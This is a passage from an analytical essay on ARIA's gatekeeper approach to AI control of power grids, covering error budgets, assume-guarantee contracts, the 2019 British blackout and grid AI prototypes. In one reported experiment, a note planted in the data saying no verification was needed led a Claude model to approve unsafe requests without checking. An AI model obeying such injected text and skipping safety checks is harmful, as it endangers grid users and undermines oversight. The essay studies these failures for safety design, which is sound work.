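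A worst-case fallback can avoid the loss from the third model. The proof can allow for every possible telecoms failure, including a complete one, instead of predicting how telecoms will behave. This removes at least the same 0.1 points of unmodelled risk and adds no error from predictions about telecoms, so the total falls to 0.7% or less. As with any worst-case assumption, the gatekeeper will refuse more orders. If it refuses too many, engineers can instead use the telecoms model only as an extra reason to refuse, and still require every order to pass the check with grid and gas. The guarantee then stays at 0.8% or better, whatever mistakes the telecoms model contains, but the gatekeeper approves no orders beyond those that pass the grid and gas check.

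How far the boundary can move under the stopping rule depends on how quickly the unmodelled risk falls. In a simple example, neighbours are arranged in rings around the grid, and the unmodelled risk is 2% when the model includes none of them. The risk could halve with each ring added, or it could fall more slowly, to 2%/(*r* + 1) after *r* rings.

| Error added per ring | Risk halves with each ring | Risk falls more slowly |
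|---|---|---|
| 0.08 points | Stop after 4 rings, with 0.13% unmodelled | Stop after 4 rings, with 0.40% unmodelled |
| 0.01 points | Stop after 7 rings, with 0.02% unmodelled | Stop after 13 rings, with 0.14% unmodelled |

The boundary stops moving outward in all four cases. With the cruder models, slowly fading effects leave three times as much risk beyond the boundary but don't push it further out. Better modelling strengthens the guarantee and moves the boundary outward.

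The budget leaves out the computation needed for the proof. Adding ten components that can each be on or off multiplies the number of combined states by 1,024, although engineers can sometimes split a large proof into parts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model may be easier to verify but less accurate, so reducing the computation this way may increase the error counted in the budget.

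### Is the world too complex to model?

Some critics doubt that the total could ever be small enough to be useful. Dickson argues in a 2024 essay on the limitations of formal verification that the physical world is too complex for strong proofs about what an AI will do in it. Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about cautious models support this view. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a similar objection and mention chaotic dynamics as one reason an accurate model might be impossible even in principle.

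Their reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty works for uncertainty that engineers know about, but the resulting guarantee may still be too weak to use. If a real grid behaved like Buldyrev and colleagues' networks, and a storm might destroy 37% to 40% of its nodes, the forecast would have to range from about 41% of the nodes still working to none. A model also cannot represent uncertainty about a shared substation that nobody has noticed.

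They also note that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, so if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

This is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on testing, because a test also assumes that future conditions will resemble its own. It is less convincing against physical precautions. A telecoms site with twelve hours of generator fuel can keep running through any shorter power cut, whether the cause is a storm, a trader or an AI. Dalrymple and colleagues could respond that this, too, is a world model, with assumptions about how long power cuts last and whether the generator starts. Even so, the best response to complexity may often be to make the neighbouring system sturdier, so that a very small model of it is enough.

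Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write accurate models of systems as complex as the world economy, and suggest that AI could write them or learn them from data. They warn that many machine-learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in new situations. Weighting many candidate models by how well each fits the evidence would solve this in theory, but doing so exactly usually takes too much computation, so they look to approximations. For a grid, the new situations include the rare nights when gas, power and telecoms fail together. A model trained mostly on ordinary days could have a very low measured error and still be wrong on those nights.

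## Can agreements at the interface replace models of the neighbours?

A grid company that can't model the gas network accurately can ask the gas company for a guarantee instead. The gas company might promise to keep the pressure at each power station above a stated minimum, as long as its compressors receive electricity. The gatekeeper's world model then needs only one figure about the gas network, and the gas company's engineers, who know the pipes, work out whether they can meet it. This is probably the strongest technical reply to boundary creep. On this view, the grid still depends on its neighbours, but the gatekeeper's model doesn't have to contain them.

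Ride-through rules for data centres and position limits for traders already work roughly like agreements at the interface. Computer scientists and control engineers have found a way to combine the guarantees in many such agreements into a proof about a whole network, even when the guarantees depend on one another.

### What a contract requires

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair of statements at an interface: what a system assumes about its inputs, and what it guarantees about its outputs if the assumption holds. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, a work that ARIA funded, define it for a system with a state *s*. The system receives an input *i*, moves to a next state *u*(*s*, *i*) and produces an output *v*(*s*). Engineers choose a condition φ for safe states, a condition α for acceptable inputs and a condition γ for acceptable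 outputs. The system satisfies the contract if

φ(*s*) and α(*i*) ⇒ φ(*u*(*s*, *i*)),

φ(*s*) ⇒ γ(*v*(*s*)).

In words, a safe state and an acceptable input lead to another safe state, and a safe state gives an acceptable output. For a gas network, φ might require the pressure in every pipe to stay between two limits. The assumption α might be that every compressor has electricity, and the guarantee γ that each power station receives gas at 40 bar or more. If the network starts in a safe state and its inputs stay acceptable, the first line implies that it stays safe at every later step, and the second implies that the power stations stay supplied.

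The composition rule covers several systems at once. Suppose that each of *n* systems satisfies its own contract, with assumption αᵢ and guarantee γᵢ. Let α be what engineers assume about everything outside the whole network, and γ what they want the whole network to guarantee. The network satisfies the contract (α, γ) if

γ₁ and … and γₙ and α ⇒ α₁ and … and αₙ,

γ₁ and … and γₙ ⇒ γ.

The systems' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must cover everything that any of the systems assumes. The guarantees must also imply the guarantee that engineers want for the whole. Engineers can check both conditions with a list of contracts and a diagram of the connections, without looking inside all the systems at once.

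The rule bears on premise 6 of the argument for boundary creep, that each new neighbour brings in others. The gas network may well depend on telecoms, but that dependence belongs in a contract between the gas company and a telecoms company. Engineers still have to model every system that makes a guarantee, but no single model has to grow. The assumption α remains, and for a grid it would include the weather.

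Capucci and Myers add a rule that a contract proved for a simpler model carries over to the real system if every step of the real system corresponds to a step of the model. The gas company could therefore check its contract on a coarse model of its own pipes. So far this is all algebra, and they leave practical tools to future work.

### When each guarantee relies on the other

The grid needs gas and the gas network needs electricity, so each contract assumes what the other guarantees, which looks circular.

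The reasoning is sound because it moves forward in time. If both guarantees hold now, each system is receiving acceptable inputs, so each will be in a safe state at the next step and both guarantees will still hold. Only the starting state needs a separate check. Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2018) prove their result this way in *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, extending the guarantees by one time step in each round. In continuous time there is no next step, and the argument can fail for systems with badly behaved equations, though mild conditions rule this out.

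A circular contract also needs numbers that fit together. Let *G* be the largest disturbance to the grid and *N* the largest disturbance to the gas network, both in megawatts, with lost gas counted as the electricity it would have generated. Suppose that

*G* ≤ 200 + 0.5*N*,

*N* ≤ 100 + 0.4*G*.

The grid can lose up to 200 megawatts through its own faults, plus half of any loss in the gas network. The gas network can lose up to 100 through its own faults, plus 40% of any loss on the grid. To find limits that satisfy both conditions, engineers can start with a generous pair and tighten it. Limits of 400 for the grid and 300 for gas are consistent, because if gas loses 300, the grid loses at most 350, and if the grid loses 400, gas loses at most 260. These lower figures then become the new limits.

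| Round | Limit on the grid's disturbance | Limit on the gas network's disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 MW | 300 MW |
| 1 | 350 MW | 260 MW |
| 2 | 330 MW | 240 MW |
| 3 | 320 MW | 232 MW |
| 4 | 316 MW | 228 MW |
| Final value | 312.5 MW | 225 MW |

Substituting one line into the other gives the final values directly. *G* is at most 250 + 0.2*G*, so it is at most 250/0.8 = 312.5, and *N* is at most 100 + 0.4 × 312.5 = 225.

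This method works only if the product of the two factors is below 1, which control engineers call the small-gain condition. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so a disturbance of 100 megawatts that travels from the grid to the gas network and back returns as 20 megawatts, and after a second round trip as 4. If both factors were 0.9, the product would be 0.81 and the grid's limit would rise to about 1,526 megawatts, even though neither system's own faults had grown. If the product is 1 or more, no finite pair of limits satisfies both lines, and the method gives no bound. The real disturbance would still be finite, because a gas network can't lose more gas than it carries, but the engineers would have to plan for the loss of all of it, as they would without a contract. Chen and colleagues extend the small-gain condition to curved relationships and to more than two systems.

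The limits hold even if one storm causes both the grid's 200 megawatts and the gas network's 100 in the same hour, because the calculation doesn't assume that faults are independent. The mistake with the compressors that shared a substation could still occur, but it would be in the gas company's own estimate of 100, where the company's engineers are better placed to find it. The factors are harder to trust. If engineers measured the 0.4 on mild days, it may be too low for a night like the one in Texas, when gas plants were already freezing as the power cuts reached them.

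### Contracts on test grids

Computing a controller that provably keeps a system safe gets much harder with every variable in the system's state, so dividing a grid into areas with contracts between them greatly reduces the computation. Wooding, Lavaei and Soudjani tried this in *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System* (2023), using a standard test grid with ten generators and three areas. Each area had nine state variables, too many for their tools, so they replaced each area with a three-variable model. Computing the controller for one of these smaller models took 77 minutes.

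Because the smaller model is inexact, they calculated the largest possible gap between its frequency and the full model's, and required the smaller model to stay at least that far inside the limits. When they assumed that all three areas always share the same frequency, so that no area disturbs another, the gap for the first area was 0.1016 hertz. It rose to 0.1896 hertz when they allowed for the worst frequencies that the contract permits in the neighbouring areas. In this second version, the third area could lose 100 megawatts, and no area's frequency was to fall more than 0.6 hertz. The gap for the third area was 0.1992 hertz, so about a third of the permitted fall had to be set aside for the smaller model's inaccuracy.

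Two assumptions helped Wooding and colleagues complete the proof. Their fleet of electric vehicles could connect or disconnect almost instantly, and their control system could measure the disturbances. The whole test grid had 27 state variables, whereas the model of the Polish grid in the previous section has 2,383 nodes. This is early evidence that contracts can work on a grid, but it doesn't show that they work on a national one.

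Chen and colleagues used an even smaller grid, with three generators and six points where customers draw power. Their method is more likely to scale up, because the effort grows only in proportion to the number of nodes if each node has few neighbours, as is usual on a grid.

### Finding terms that both sides can meet

Engineers rarely know in advance which guarantees will fit together. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas, 2023) presents an algorithm that searches for compatible ones. The algorithm calculates the widest range of inputs each system can tolerate, then the narrowest range of outputs it can guarantee in return. If a guarantee is too loose for a neighbour, the algorithm tightens the requirement and tries again.

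One of their two tests was a ring of heated rooms, each of which had to stay between 20 and 30 degrees. In the first round, each room could tolerate neighbours between about 22.9 and 27.1 degrees but could guarantee only that its own temperature would stay between 20 and 30, so the contracts didn't fit. The algorithm then tightened the requirement for every room to between 22.9 and 27.1. With that change, each room could tolerate neighbours between 23.3 and 26.7 and could guarantee 23.8 to 26.2, so the contracts fit. The amount of work didn't depend on the number of rooms. The other test was a line of four vehicles, in which requirements passed forward from the last vehicle to the leader.

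If a contract of the right mathematical form exists, the algorithm is guaranteed to find one only when the connections contain no loops or all the systems are identical. A grid and a gas network that depend on each other form a loop and aren't identical. The algorithm may still succeed with them, but if it fails, engineers learn only that it couldn't prove safety. When it fails, Tan and colleagues suggest merging two or more neighbouring systems into one and running the algorithm again.

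If the grid company and the gas company can't agree on terms, the suggested next step is a joint model of both networks, which then needs contracts with telecoms and whatever else the two networks depend on. Contracts were supposed to prevent this kind of boundary creep, but they only limit it to cases where negotiations fail.

*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) starts from the largest disturbance that each system can withstand while still meeting its own specification. This becomes a limit on what the neighbour may do, which reduces the disturbance the neighbour can withstand, and the process repeats until the limits stop changing. If the process ends, the contracts are correct. With two systems, they are also the most permissive contracts possible among those whose assumptions set the same limit in every direction. Monir and colleagues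 tested the method on sets of two and three small linear systems, and on a simulated direct-current microgrid of five units that had to bring every voltage within 10% of 450 volts by the fifteenth time step. The tolerances they found for the five units differed by a factor of about three.

With three or more systems, somebody has to choose how to divide each system's tolerance among its neighbours. On a real grid, this choice affects what each company pays. If the grid can absorb 1,000 megawatts of disturbance from gas and data centres together, allowing the data centres 700 leaves the gas company with 300, and the gas company may have to build storage to stay within that limit. Better AI provers should speed up the search for workable terms, but somebody will still have to decide who pays for the storage.

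Dalrymple's example specification tolerates a small probability of failure, but none of these tests used a specification of that kind. A worst-case contract can still support one, but it will usually require more of both sides than necessary. Capucci and Myers's framework already covers some systems that change state at random, and they plan to develop those cases further.

A contract also can't make an unreliable neighbour reliable. If the gas company can honestly guarantee only that pressure will be between zero and normal, the contract adds nothing to the worst-case assumption the gatekeeper would have made anyway. Many Texan power stations were close to this position in 2021 because their gas contracts allowed suppliers to interrupt delivery.

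### Britain's limit on sudden losses

British grid operators have worked for years under a rule that closely resembles an assume-guarantee contract. The *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by National Grid ESO, which then ran the British electricity system, describes the rule as it stood that year.

| Sudden loss of supply | What the operator had to ensure |
|---|---|
| Up to the normal limit, typically about 1,000 MW | Frequency stays within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz |
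| Up to the infrequent limit, 1,260 MW when the Sizewell nuclear station ran at full load | Frequency is outside that range for no more than 60 seconds |
| Larger | No set range, but automatic disconnection of some customers to prevent a collapse |

Wooding and colleagues write the first row as a logical formula: if the loss is at most 1,320 megawatts, the frequency always stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The 1,320 megawatts is the highest the normal limit can reach, and operators may cover a smaller loss on a given day.

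The rule doesn't list causes. A broken turbine, a severed cable and a closed gas valve all count as megawatts lost, so the operator can buy enough reserve without modelling the equipment. This is convenient for a gatekeeper, which can reduce the whole outside world to one figure. But the limits refer to events such as the loss of a single generating unit, and the operator set its reserve by the largest source of supply that might fail. That reserve was too small when several sources failed together in Britain in 2019.

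### The power cut of 9 August 2019

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 4:52 p.m. on a Friday. Protection equipment cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, and the line was back in normal operation about 20 seconds later, but by then the grid had lost far more supply than its operator had planned for.

| What disconnected or cut its output | Loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|
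| Small local generators, in response to the strike | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 MW | 887 MW |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford, a gas-fired power station | 244 MW | 1,131 MW |
| More small generators, because the frequency was falling fast | 350 MW | 1,481 MW |
| First gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 MW | 1,691 MW |
| Second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 MW | 1,878 MW |

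National Grid ESO had enough reserve for a loss of 1,000 megawatts, as the rule required. That reserve, which included 472 megawatts of batteries, stopped the frequency from falling below 49.1 hertz at first. The frequency had recovered to 49.2 hertz when the first gas turbine shut down. With no reserve left, it fell to 48.8 hertz. Automatic equipment then disconnected about 5% of demand, and 1.1 million customers lost power for 15 to 45 minutes. *What happened on August 9th*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, puts the time from the lightning strike to the disconnection at less than 80 seconds.

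No single item in the table exceeds 1,000 megawatts. The operator's guarantee failed because one lightning strike set off several losses at once. This was another common-cause failure, even though the rule was meant to make causes irrelevant. The operator knew that some of these losses were linked. National Grid ESO writes that small generators are expected to disconnect when lightning hits a transmission line, but it calls the near-simultaneous loss of the two large ones extremely rare. Adding the expected 150 megawatts to the largest single source would have required more reserve, but still less than 1,481 megawatts.

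Even the size of the loss is uncertain. The table uses the operator's figures, which include 500 megawatts lost from small generators. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, estimated that small generators lost at least 1,300 megawatts over the whole event, according to Current±'s *Blackout investigation what went wrong at Hornsea One and Little Barford*. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* reports that the companies running the local networks still had no detailed monitoring of these generators, many years after large numbers of them had begun to connect.

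The operator also relied on promises from companies that sell fast reserve. Some delivered about 25% less than they should have, according to Current±. Ofgem didn't think that better delivery would have prevented the disconnection. But *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) built a simulation that closely matched the recorded frequency, and concluded that widespread disconnection was avoidable if a higher share of the reserve had arrived. The close match gives this conclusion some weight, though any such estimate depends on the uncertain losses among small generators.

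About 60 trains of one type shut down when the grid frequency fell below 49 hertz, and half of them needed a technician to restart them. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) attributes the shutdowns to the trains' own automatic safety systems and counts more than 500 disrupted rail services. Ofgem's *Companies pay £10.5 million over 9 August power cut* adds that the Office of Rail and Road, the railway regulator, found software flaws on some trains.

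In contract terms, the trains assumed a frequency of at least 49 hertz, but nobody had guaranteed it. After a loss above the limit, the frequency could fall to 48.8 hertz before the grid's emergency system began to act. Comparing those two numbers would have revealed the mismatch years earlier, without a model of the trains or the grid. This kind of check takes little effort, and the composition rule requires it at every interface. National Grid ESO recommended reviewing the train settings and suggested considering standards for the disturbances that hospitals, transport and emergency services should be able to withstand.

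### Checking assumptions while the grid runs

A contract gives no protection once one of its assumptions fails, so a gatekeeper that relies on contracts still needs the monitoring and the backup controller that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. On a power grid, the backup might keep the system running by disconnecting some customers.

The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. If the frequency is at 49.5 hertz and falling by 0.1 hertz per second, a backup that must act before 48.8 hertz has seven seconds, including the time for the measurement to arrive and the equipment to respond. The backup's certificate should therefore state the conditions from which the backup can still recover, and the monitor should trigger before the grid leaves those conditions.

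Chen and colleagues simulated a gentler form of supervision on their nine-node grid. For each node, they used the contract to calculate a set of safe states and defined a function *b* that equals 1 at the normal operating point and 0 at the edge of the set. The supervisor enforces

rate of change of *b* ≥ −κ*b*,

where κ is a positive constant. If κ is 0.5 per second, *b* may fall by up to 0.4 per second when it is at 0.8, but by only 0.05 per second when it is at 0.1, and at 0 it may not fall at all. The supervisor passes on any order that meets this condition. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that brings the order within the condition. In the simulation, the frequency deviation stayed within its limit throughout.

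Correcting an order causes less disruption than refusing it, but the safe sets come from the contract. If a neighbouring node moves outside its guaranteed range, there may be no correction that keeps *b* above zero. The supervisor therefore cannot replace a backup that works when the neighbours violate the contract.

Britain's automatic disconnection is a real backup of this type. Relays on the local networks respond to low frequency by disconnecting customers whom the network companies have chosen in advance. They need no world model, no data from power stations and no agreement about what went wrong. In 2019 they contained the failure, and extra generation ordered by the control room helped bring the frequency back to 50 hertz within five minutes. The relays also disconnected Newcastle airport. This kind of disconnection is designed for a grid that is short of power, so it didn't help in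 Spain in 2025, when the problem was high voltage.

In 2019, a monitor might have cut demand as soon as the total loss passed 1,000 megawatts, when the assumption behind the operator's guarantee had clearly failed. That might have kept the frequency above 49 hertz and the trains running. But the grid was recovering from a loss of 1,481 megawatts before the next turbine shut down. A strict monitor would sometimes disconnect hundreds of thousands of people during disturbances that the grid would have survived.

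Some assumptions are also impossible to monitor in time. The crucial assumption about Hornsea was that the wind farm would keep running if lightning struck a line. Sensors that measure the current gas pressure or frequency can't confirm this before a strike. Engineers have to test the equipment beforehand, or simulate it with a model detailed enough to reproduce its response to a fault. *GB power disruption 9 August 2019 final report*, from E3C, a committee of government, regulator and industry, therefore called for better compliance testing and modelling of new and modified generators.

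### Who makes sure that promises are kept

The gatekeeper can leave out a model of the neighbour only if someone else does this testing. In Britain in 2019, the arrangements differed considerably between neighbours.

Large power stations had to meet a technical code governing their behaviour during and after a fault. New stations went through an extensive process to show that they met it, but National Grid ESO notes that generators were responsible for assuring themselves that they complied. After the power cut, the companies behind Hornsea and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million into a fund for energy consumers. Two local network companies paid £1.5 million between them because they had reconnected customers before the operator told them to, which could have endangered the recovery. These payments may make the companies more careful in future, but they couldn't restore the power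 missing at 4:52 p.m.

Smaller generators could operate without a licence from Ofgem. Ofgem recommended a review of the rules for them, including the option of licensing them, which would need government action. It also wanted the grid operator and the local network companies to be able to see these generators' output in real time. Ofgem had no formal powers over the railways and could only liaise with the rail regulator.

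Ofgem also recommended that the grid operator model complex generators better. So even with a simple contract about megawatts, the regulator still wanted some modelling of the systems on the other side. As with data centres, the models can be narrow, and an independent tester could run them just as well as the gatekeeper could.

Under a contract, the gatekeeper therefore relies on the neighbour's promise instead of knowledge of the neighbour. The promise is only as reliable as the testing, measurement and penalties that back it. Whoever carries these out gains some power over the neighbour, even if the gatekeeper's own model never extends beyond the grid.

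## What do existing grid systems and shared infrastructure models include?

AI systems built to act on a grid, or to check such actions, model the electrical network and sometimes the devices on it. None of the four prototypes below includes a gas pipeline or a telecoms link. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) uses a team of language-model agents to clear overloads and voltage problems. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) describes Rafy's TwinGridShield (2026), which tests each action a language model proposes on a software copy of the network. The paper then proposes a gate that also tests the data behind the copy. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) trains software agents to run home batteries, heat pumps and small generators.

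| System | In the model | Outside input | What it may refuse | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-Agent | Lines, switches, batteries, customers' demand | Starting levels of demand and generation | A plan that leaves a limit broken or breaks another | Standard test networks, including ones with 30 and 69 nodes |
| TwinGridShield | Power flows, but not voltage limits | Line ratings and network layout, from records | Any action that fails the check | Correct records, then line ratings 20% too high |
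| Xia's gate | Lines, voltage equipment and solar settings on a local network | Solar data, demand forecasts, meter readings | A request to export more solar power | 1,654 requests on a simulated network with 123 nodes |
| GradMAP | A local network and the devices in 1,000 homes | Tariffs, outdoor temperature, solar output, other demand | Nothing | Simulation on the same standard network |

These checks mostly simulate one outcome of an action, whereas Dalrymple's design requires a proof that covers a whole disturbance set. The gap extends beyond electricity. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys power, vehicles and robotics, computing and telecoms, and finds little integration of formal verification and runtime monitoring in any of them.

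### What Grid-Agent and TwinGridShield leave out

In Grid-Agent, a planning agent proposes switch operations, battery use or cuts in demand. A second agent tries the plan on a copy of the network, and a third recalculates the power flows. If the plan leaves a limit broken or causes a new problem, the third agent reverses the changes and the planner tries again. Zhang and colleagues present the system as exploratory.

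The model represents a cut in demand as

new demand = old demand × (1 − γ),

where γ is the share to cut. With γ at 0.4, a customer drawing 10 megawatts drops to 6. The equation treats a housing estate and a gas processing plant alike, so the validator could approve the kind of cut that took power from gas facilities in Texas. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models can take account of things like critical customers, which are hard to write into a conventional optimiser. But in this design that knowledge reaches the planner and not the check on the planner, and a safety guarantee can rest only on the check.

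TwinGridShield released no unsafe actions when its records were correct, but Xia points out that this only confirms that the system followed its own rule. When the records overstated the lines' capacity by 20%, it accepted 30% of unsafe actions, and this failure did not involve any neighbouring system. Its simplified model also omits voltage limits, which Xia leaves for future work, so it would have missed the danger building up in Spain in 2025. For comparison, Xia built a version that does calculate voltage. This enlarges the model by adding detail about the same wires, but does not move its boundary.

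### Better evidence for the same model

Xia's gate handles requests from solar installations to raise their output limits. Extra solar power pushes up the local voltage, which must stay within 5% of its nominal level. An ordinary gate predicts the new voltage from an estimate of the network's current state. The AI that makes the request uses the same estimate, so if the data behind it are false, the AI and the gate will make the same error.

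Suppose the true voltage is 104.5% of nominal, false solar data make it look like 103.5%, and the request would add 1 percentage point. The ordinary gate predicts 104.5% and approves the request, and the voltage rises to 105.5%. Xia's gate adds the predicted rise to a customer's smart meter reading, gets 105.5% and refuses. If the meter reads at most 0.3 points too low and the predicted rise is at most 0.1 points too small, an approved request can push the voltage at that meter at most 0.4 points over the limit, however false the solar data are.

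In the simulation, false solar data led the ordinary gate to approve 95% of unsafe requests, even with statistical tests for bad data. Xia's gate approved 3.1%. It also refused 22% of safe requests, though Xia had deliberately chosen requests close to the limit. Using a wider safety margin instead, set at 1% of nominal voltage, worked poorly because it blocked every safe request in the test and still let through 22% of the unsafe ones.

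How the gate uses the readings matters too. When Xia fed the same four meter readings into the network estimate, the estimate typically moved only 16% of the way back towards the true value. In the example above, the estimate would rise from 103.5% to 103.66%, and the gate would still approve.

More meters catch more unsafe requests, but each one brings another chance that a meter error will block a safe request.

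| Meter readings per request | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 37% |

Attacks that Xia tailored to the gate got 20% of unsafe requests through, because the predicted rise still depended partly on data an attacker could influence. The gate was also vulnerable to errors in the operator's records, which may assign a solar installation to the wrong one of a local network's three phases (in effect, three parallel circuits). With this error, Xia's gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the ordinary gate. The meters help less here because the operator uses the same records to interpret them. One clerical error can therefore cause a common-cause failure, corrupting both the model and the evidence that could reveal the model is wrong.

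All this is a reason to collect more evidence about the grid before modelling anything beyond it. The gate needs only permission to read meters, the lowest degree of authority, unless it tests the predicted rise. It can do that by first granting a quarter or half of the request and measuring what happens, but this requires acting on the grid itself. Reading meters on demand takes minutes, so none of this would help against a failure that spreads in seconds.

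### Advice and refusal compared

Xia also ran an experiment that gave the checker two different degrees of authority, advising and refusing. Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, decided on solar requests with the checker available as a tool. In one version the models could ignore the checker, and in the other the simulated grid carried out only approvals that the checker had verified.

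| Who decided | Violations when the check was optional | Violations when it was compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| A script that never used the checker | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Haiku used the optional checker in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them, so making it compulsory changed little. The small increases could be due to chance, and almost all the models' violations were requests that the checker had wrongly passed. The power to refuse did stop the careless script, but the script then released no solar power. A careful AI can also become careless. In another of Xia's tests, a note in the data saying that no verification was required led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter.

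Neither version had any authority beyond the solar installations, and the gate considered each request on its own. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, warns that one agent may come to work across the whole energy system while permission is still granted separately for each action and layer. For example, if the voltage is at 104.2%, two requests that each add 0.5 percentage points are acceptable alone but together exceed the limit. A gate that checks both against the same starting reading would approve them both. Checking their combined effect would prevent this, and may require a wider view of the AI's own actions but not of the gas network.

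### SAGEflex and the inside of the home

GradMAP came out of SAGEflex, the ARIA-funded project at Oxford. One of the project's objectives was to extend its software to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow. The two key outputs PSAL Oxford lists are both control methods. One is GradMAP, and the other lets AI data centres help steady the grid's frequency by limiting the power their processors draw.

GradMAP's model goes further into customers' property than the other three. For a home with a heat pump, it predicts the indoor temperature:

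next temperature = temperature + (Δ*t*/*C*) × ((outdoor − indoor)/*R* + *COP* × *P*).

Here *C* is the heat the building stores per degree, *R* is its resistance to heat loss, *P* is the electricity the pump uses, and *COP* is the heat the pump delivers per unit of electricity. In an example with invented figures, a house is at 20 degrees when it is 0 degrees outside, *R* is 5 degrees per kilowatt, and *C* is 5 kilowatt-hours per degree. The house loses 4 kilowatts of heat, so with the pump off it cools by about 0.8 degrees in an hour. If the residents accept a drop of one degree, the pump can stay off for a little over an hour.

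Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn had to model what heat pumps do inside the home because their agents were going to run them, not because a proof had failed. The agents' authority was decided first and the model was extended to match, whereas boundary creep predicts that the model expands first and authority follows.

The model also covers much more of the network in training than in use. During training, the software calculates voltages across the whole local network and penalises decisions that break the limits. Afterwards, each agent sees only its own home's data and doesn't communicate with the others. Zhou and colleagues trained 1,000 agents in 15 minutes on one workstation, and in new test cases the agents' costs and violations were among the lowest of the methods compared. But nothing checks an agent's decision before the device acts on it, so the system dispatches devices without a gatekeeper.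 It also depends on the network company sharing its model with whoever trains the agents.

The world models in the published prototypes haven't expanded. This is weak evidence against boundary creep, because a simulated network includes only the surroundings its designer adds. Xia's simulation contains false data, wrong phases and misreported switches, and Xia's gate handles exactly those problems. The simulation has no gas compressors that could fail. Designers would come under pressure to model gas or telecoms only when a gatekeeper was used on a real grid or in a test that included those systems.

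### A common language for models

Infrastructure models can span several sectors even when no gatekeeper's proof requires it. Britain's Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo) links data from energy, water and telecoms, and the United States set up a National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center. Neither approves an AI's orders.

ARIA wants to make such links routine. Dalrymple gives the example of an epidemic model linked to a grid model. Suppose a city's evening demand can fall anywhere between 1,500 and 2,400 megawatts, but drops below 1,900 only during a lockdown. A grid model alone has to cover a range of 900 megawatts. If the epidemic model can rule out a lockdown, the range shrinks to 500. The link adds little to tonight's dispatch, because the government would already have announced any lockdown. It is more useful for planning maintenance two months ahead, but the proof about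 the grid then depends on someone's prediction of what ministers will decide.

Models from different fields are hard to connect because each field describes its systems differently. A gas engineer may use differential equations, while a telecoms engineer may use a diagram of states and the probabilities of moving between them. ARIA wants a language in which people can write all these kinds of model and connect them. This language would be more basic than a fixed list of the things that exist in the world and how they relate. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for the SQL database language.

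The language is still an aim. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the theory teams' intended output as a single definition the length of a dissertation. In November 2025, Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* reported that one researcher, David Jaz Myers, was supposed to merge the many teams' formalisms, which "would be a huge job", and that Dalrymple had recently changed the plan.

### Proofs that keep the data private

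A common language could help a gas company keep its model private. The company could write its model in that language, prove that the model meets the company's contract with the grid, and send the gatekeeper only the certificate. Both sides would define pressure the same way, at the same point on the pipe, and software could detect mismatches like the one in 2019 between British trains and the grid's emergency frequency.

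An ordinary certificate may still reveal sensitive information, because checking it can require the model it refers to. A map of a country's gas compressors would interest saboteurs as well as competitors. Ammann therefore lists certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information among the programme's open problems, and suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, may help. In outline, the gas company would publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its model without revealing it, and then prove that the pressure stays above 40 bar in that model. The gatekeeper would check the proof against the commitment.

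The sealed model still might not describe the real pipes. Ammann also raises this problem, saying that whoever receives a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the right system. An inspector would probably have to see the model to check this, so the model would be secret from the gatekeeper but not from everyone.

Privacy can also hide a common cause of failure. A gas company and a telecoms company might each send a valid certificate that assumes a working electricity supply, but neither certificate would reveal that both companies depend on the same substation. The companies could use a cryptographic method to compare their lists of substations and disclose only the shared entries. This works only if both lists use the same name for the substation, which a common language would help ensure.

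### Cheaper contracts and cheaper extensions

Tools that make contracts easier to write also make it easier to add models of neighbouring infrastructure. Suppose a detailed model of the gas network would save a grid company £5 million in reserve, a telecoms model £600,000 and a water model £150,000. If each costs £1 million to build, only the gas model is worth having. If the neighbouring operators already maintain models in the shared language and connecting one costs £100,000, all three are worth having. Ammann also wants a database that can add new facts without rechecking everything already in it, which would lower the cost further.

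A cheap connection doesn't make the neighbour's model more accurate. In the earlier error budget, the telecoms model added more risk than it removed. A connection price of £1 million would have kept engineers from including it. At £100,000 they need the discipline to leave it out, especially as the savings in reserve will show up in the accounts long before the errors do.

The grid company will often prefer connecting to the gas company's full model over relying on a contract. A contract that promises pressure will stay above 40 bar omits what the gas company knows about a given night, when pressure may be certain to stay above 55. With the full model, the gatekeeper could approve more orders. The gas company prefers a contract, which protects its data and leaves its engineers in charge of its network. Contracts have a good chance of preventing boundary creep as long as the gas company is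 free to withhold its model. If somebody can compel it to share, a common language removes most of the remaining obstacles to boundary creep.

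## Does a wider model bring wider authority?

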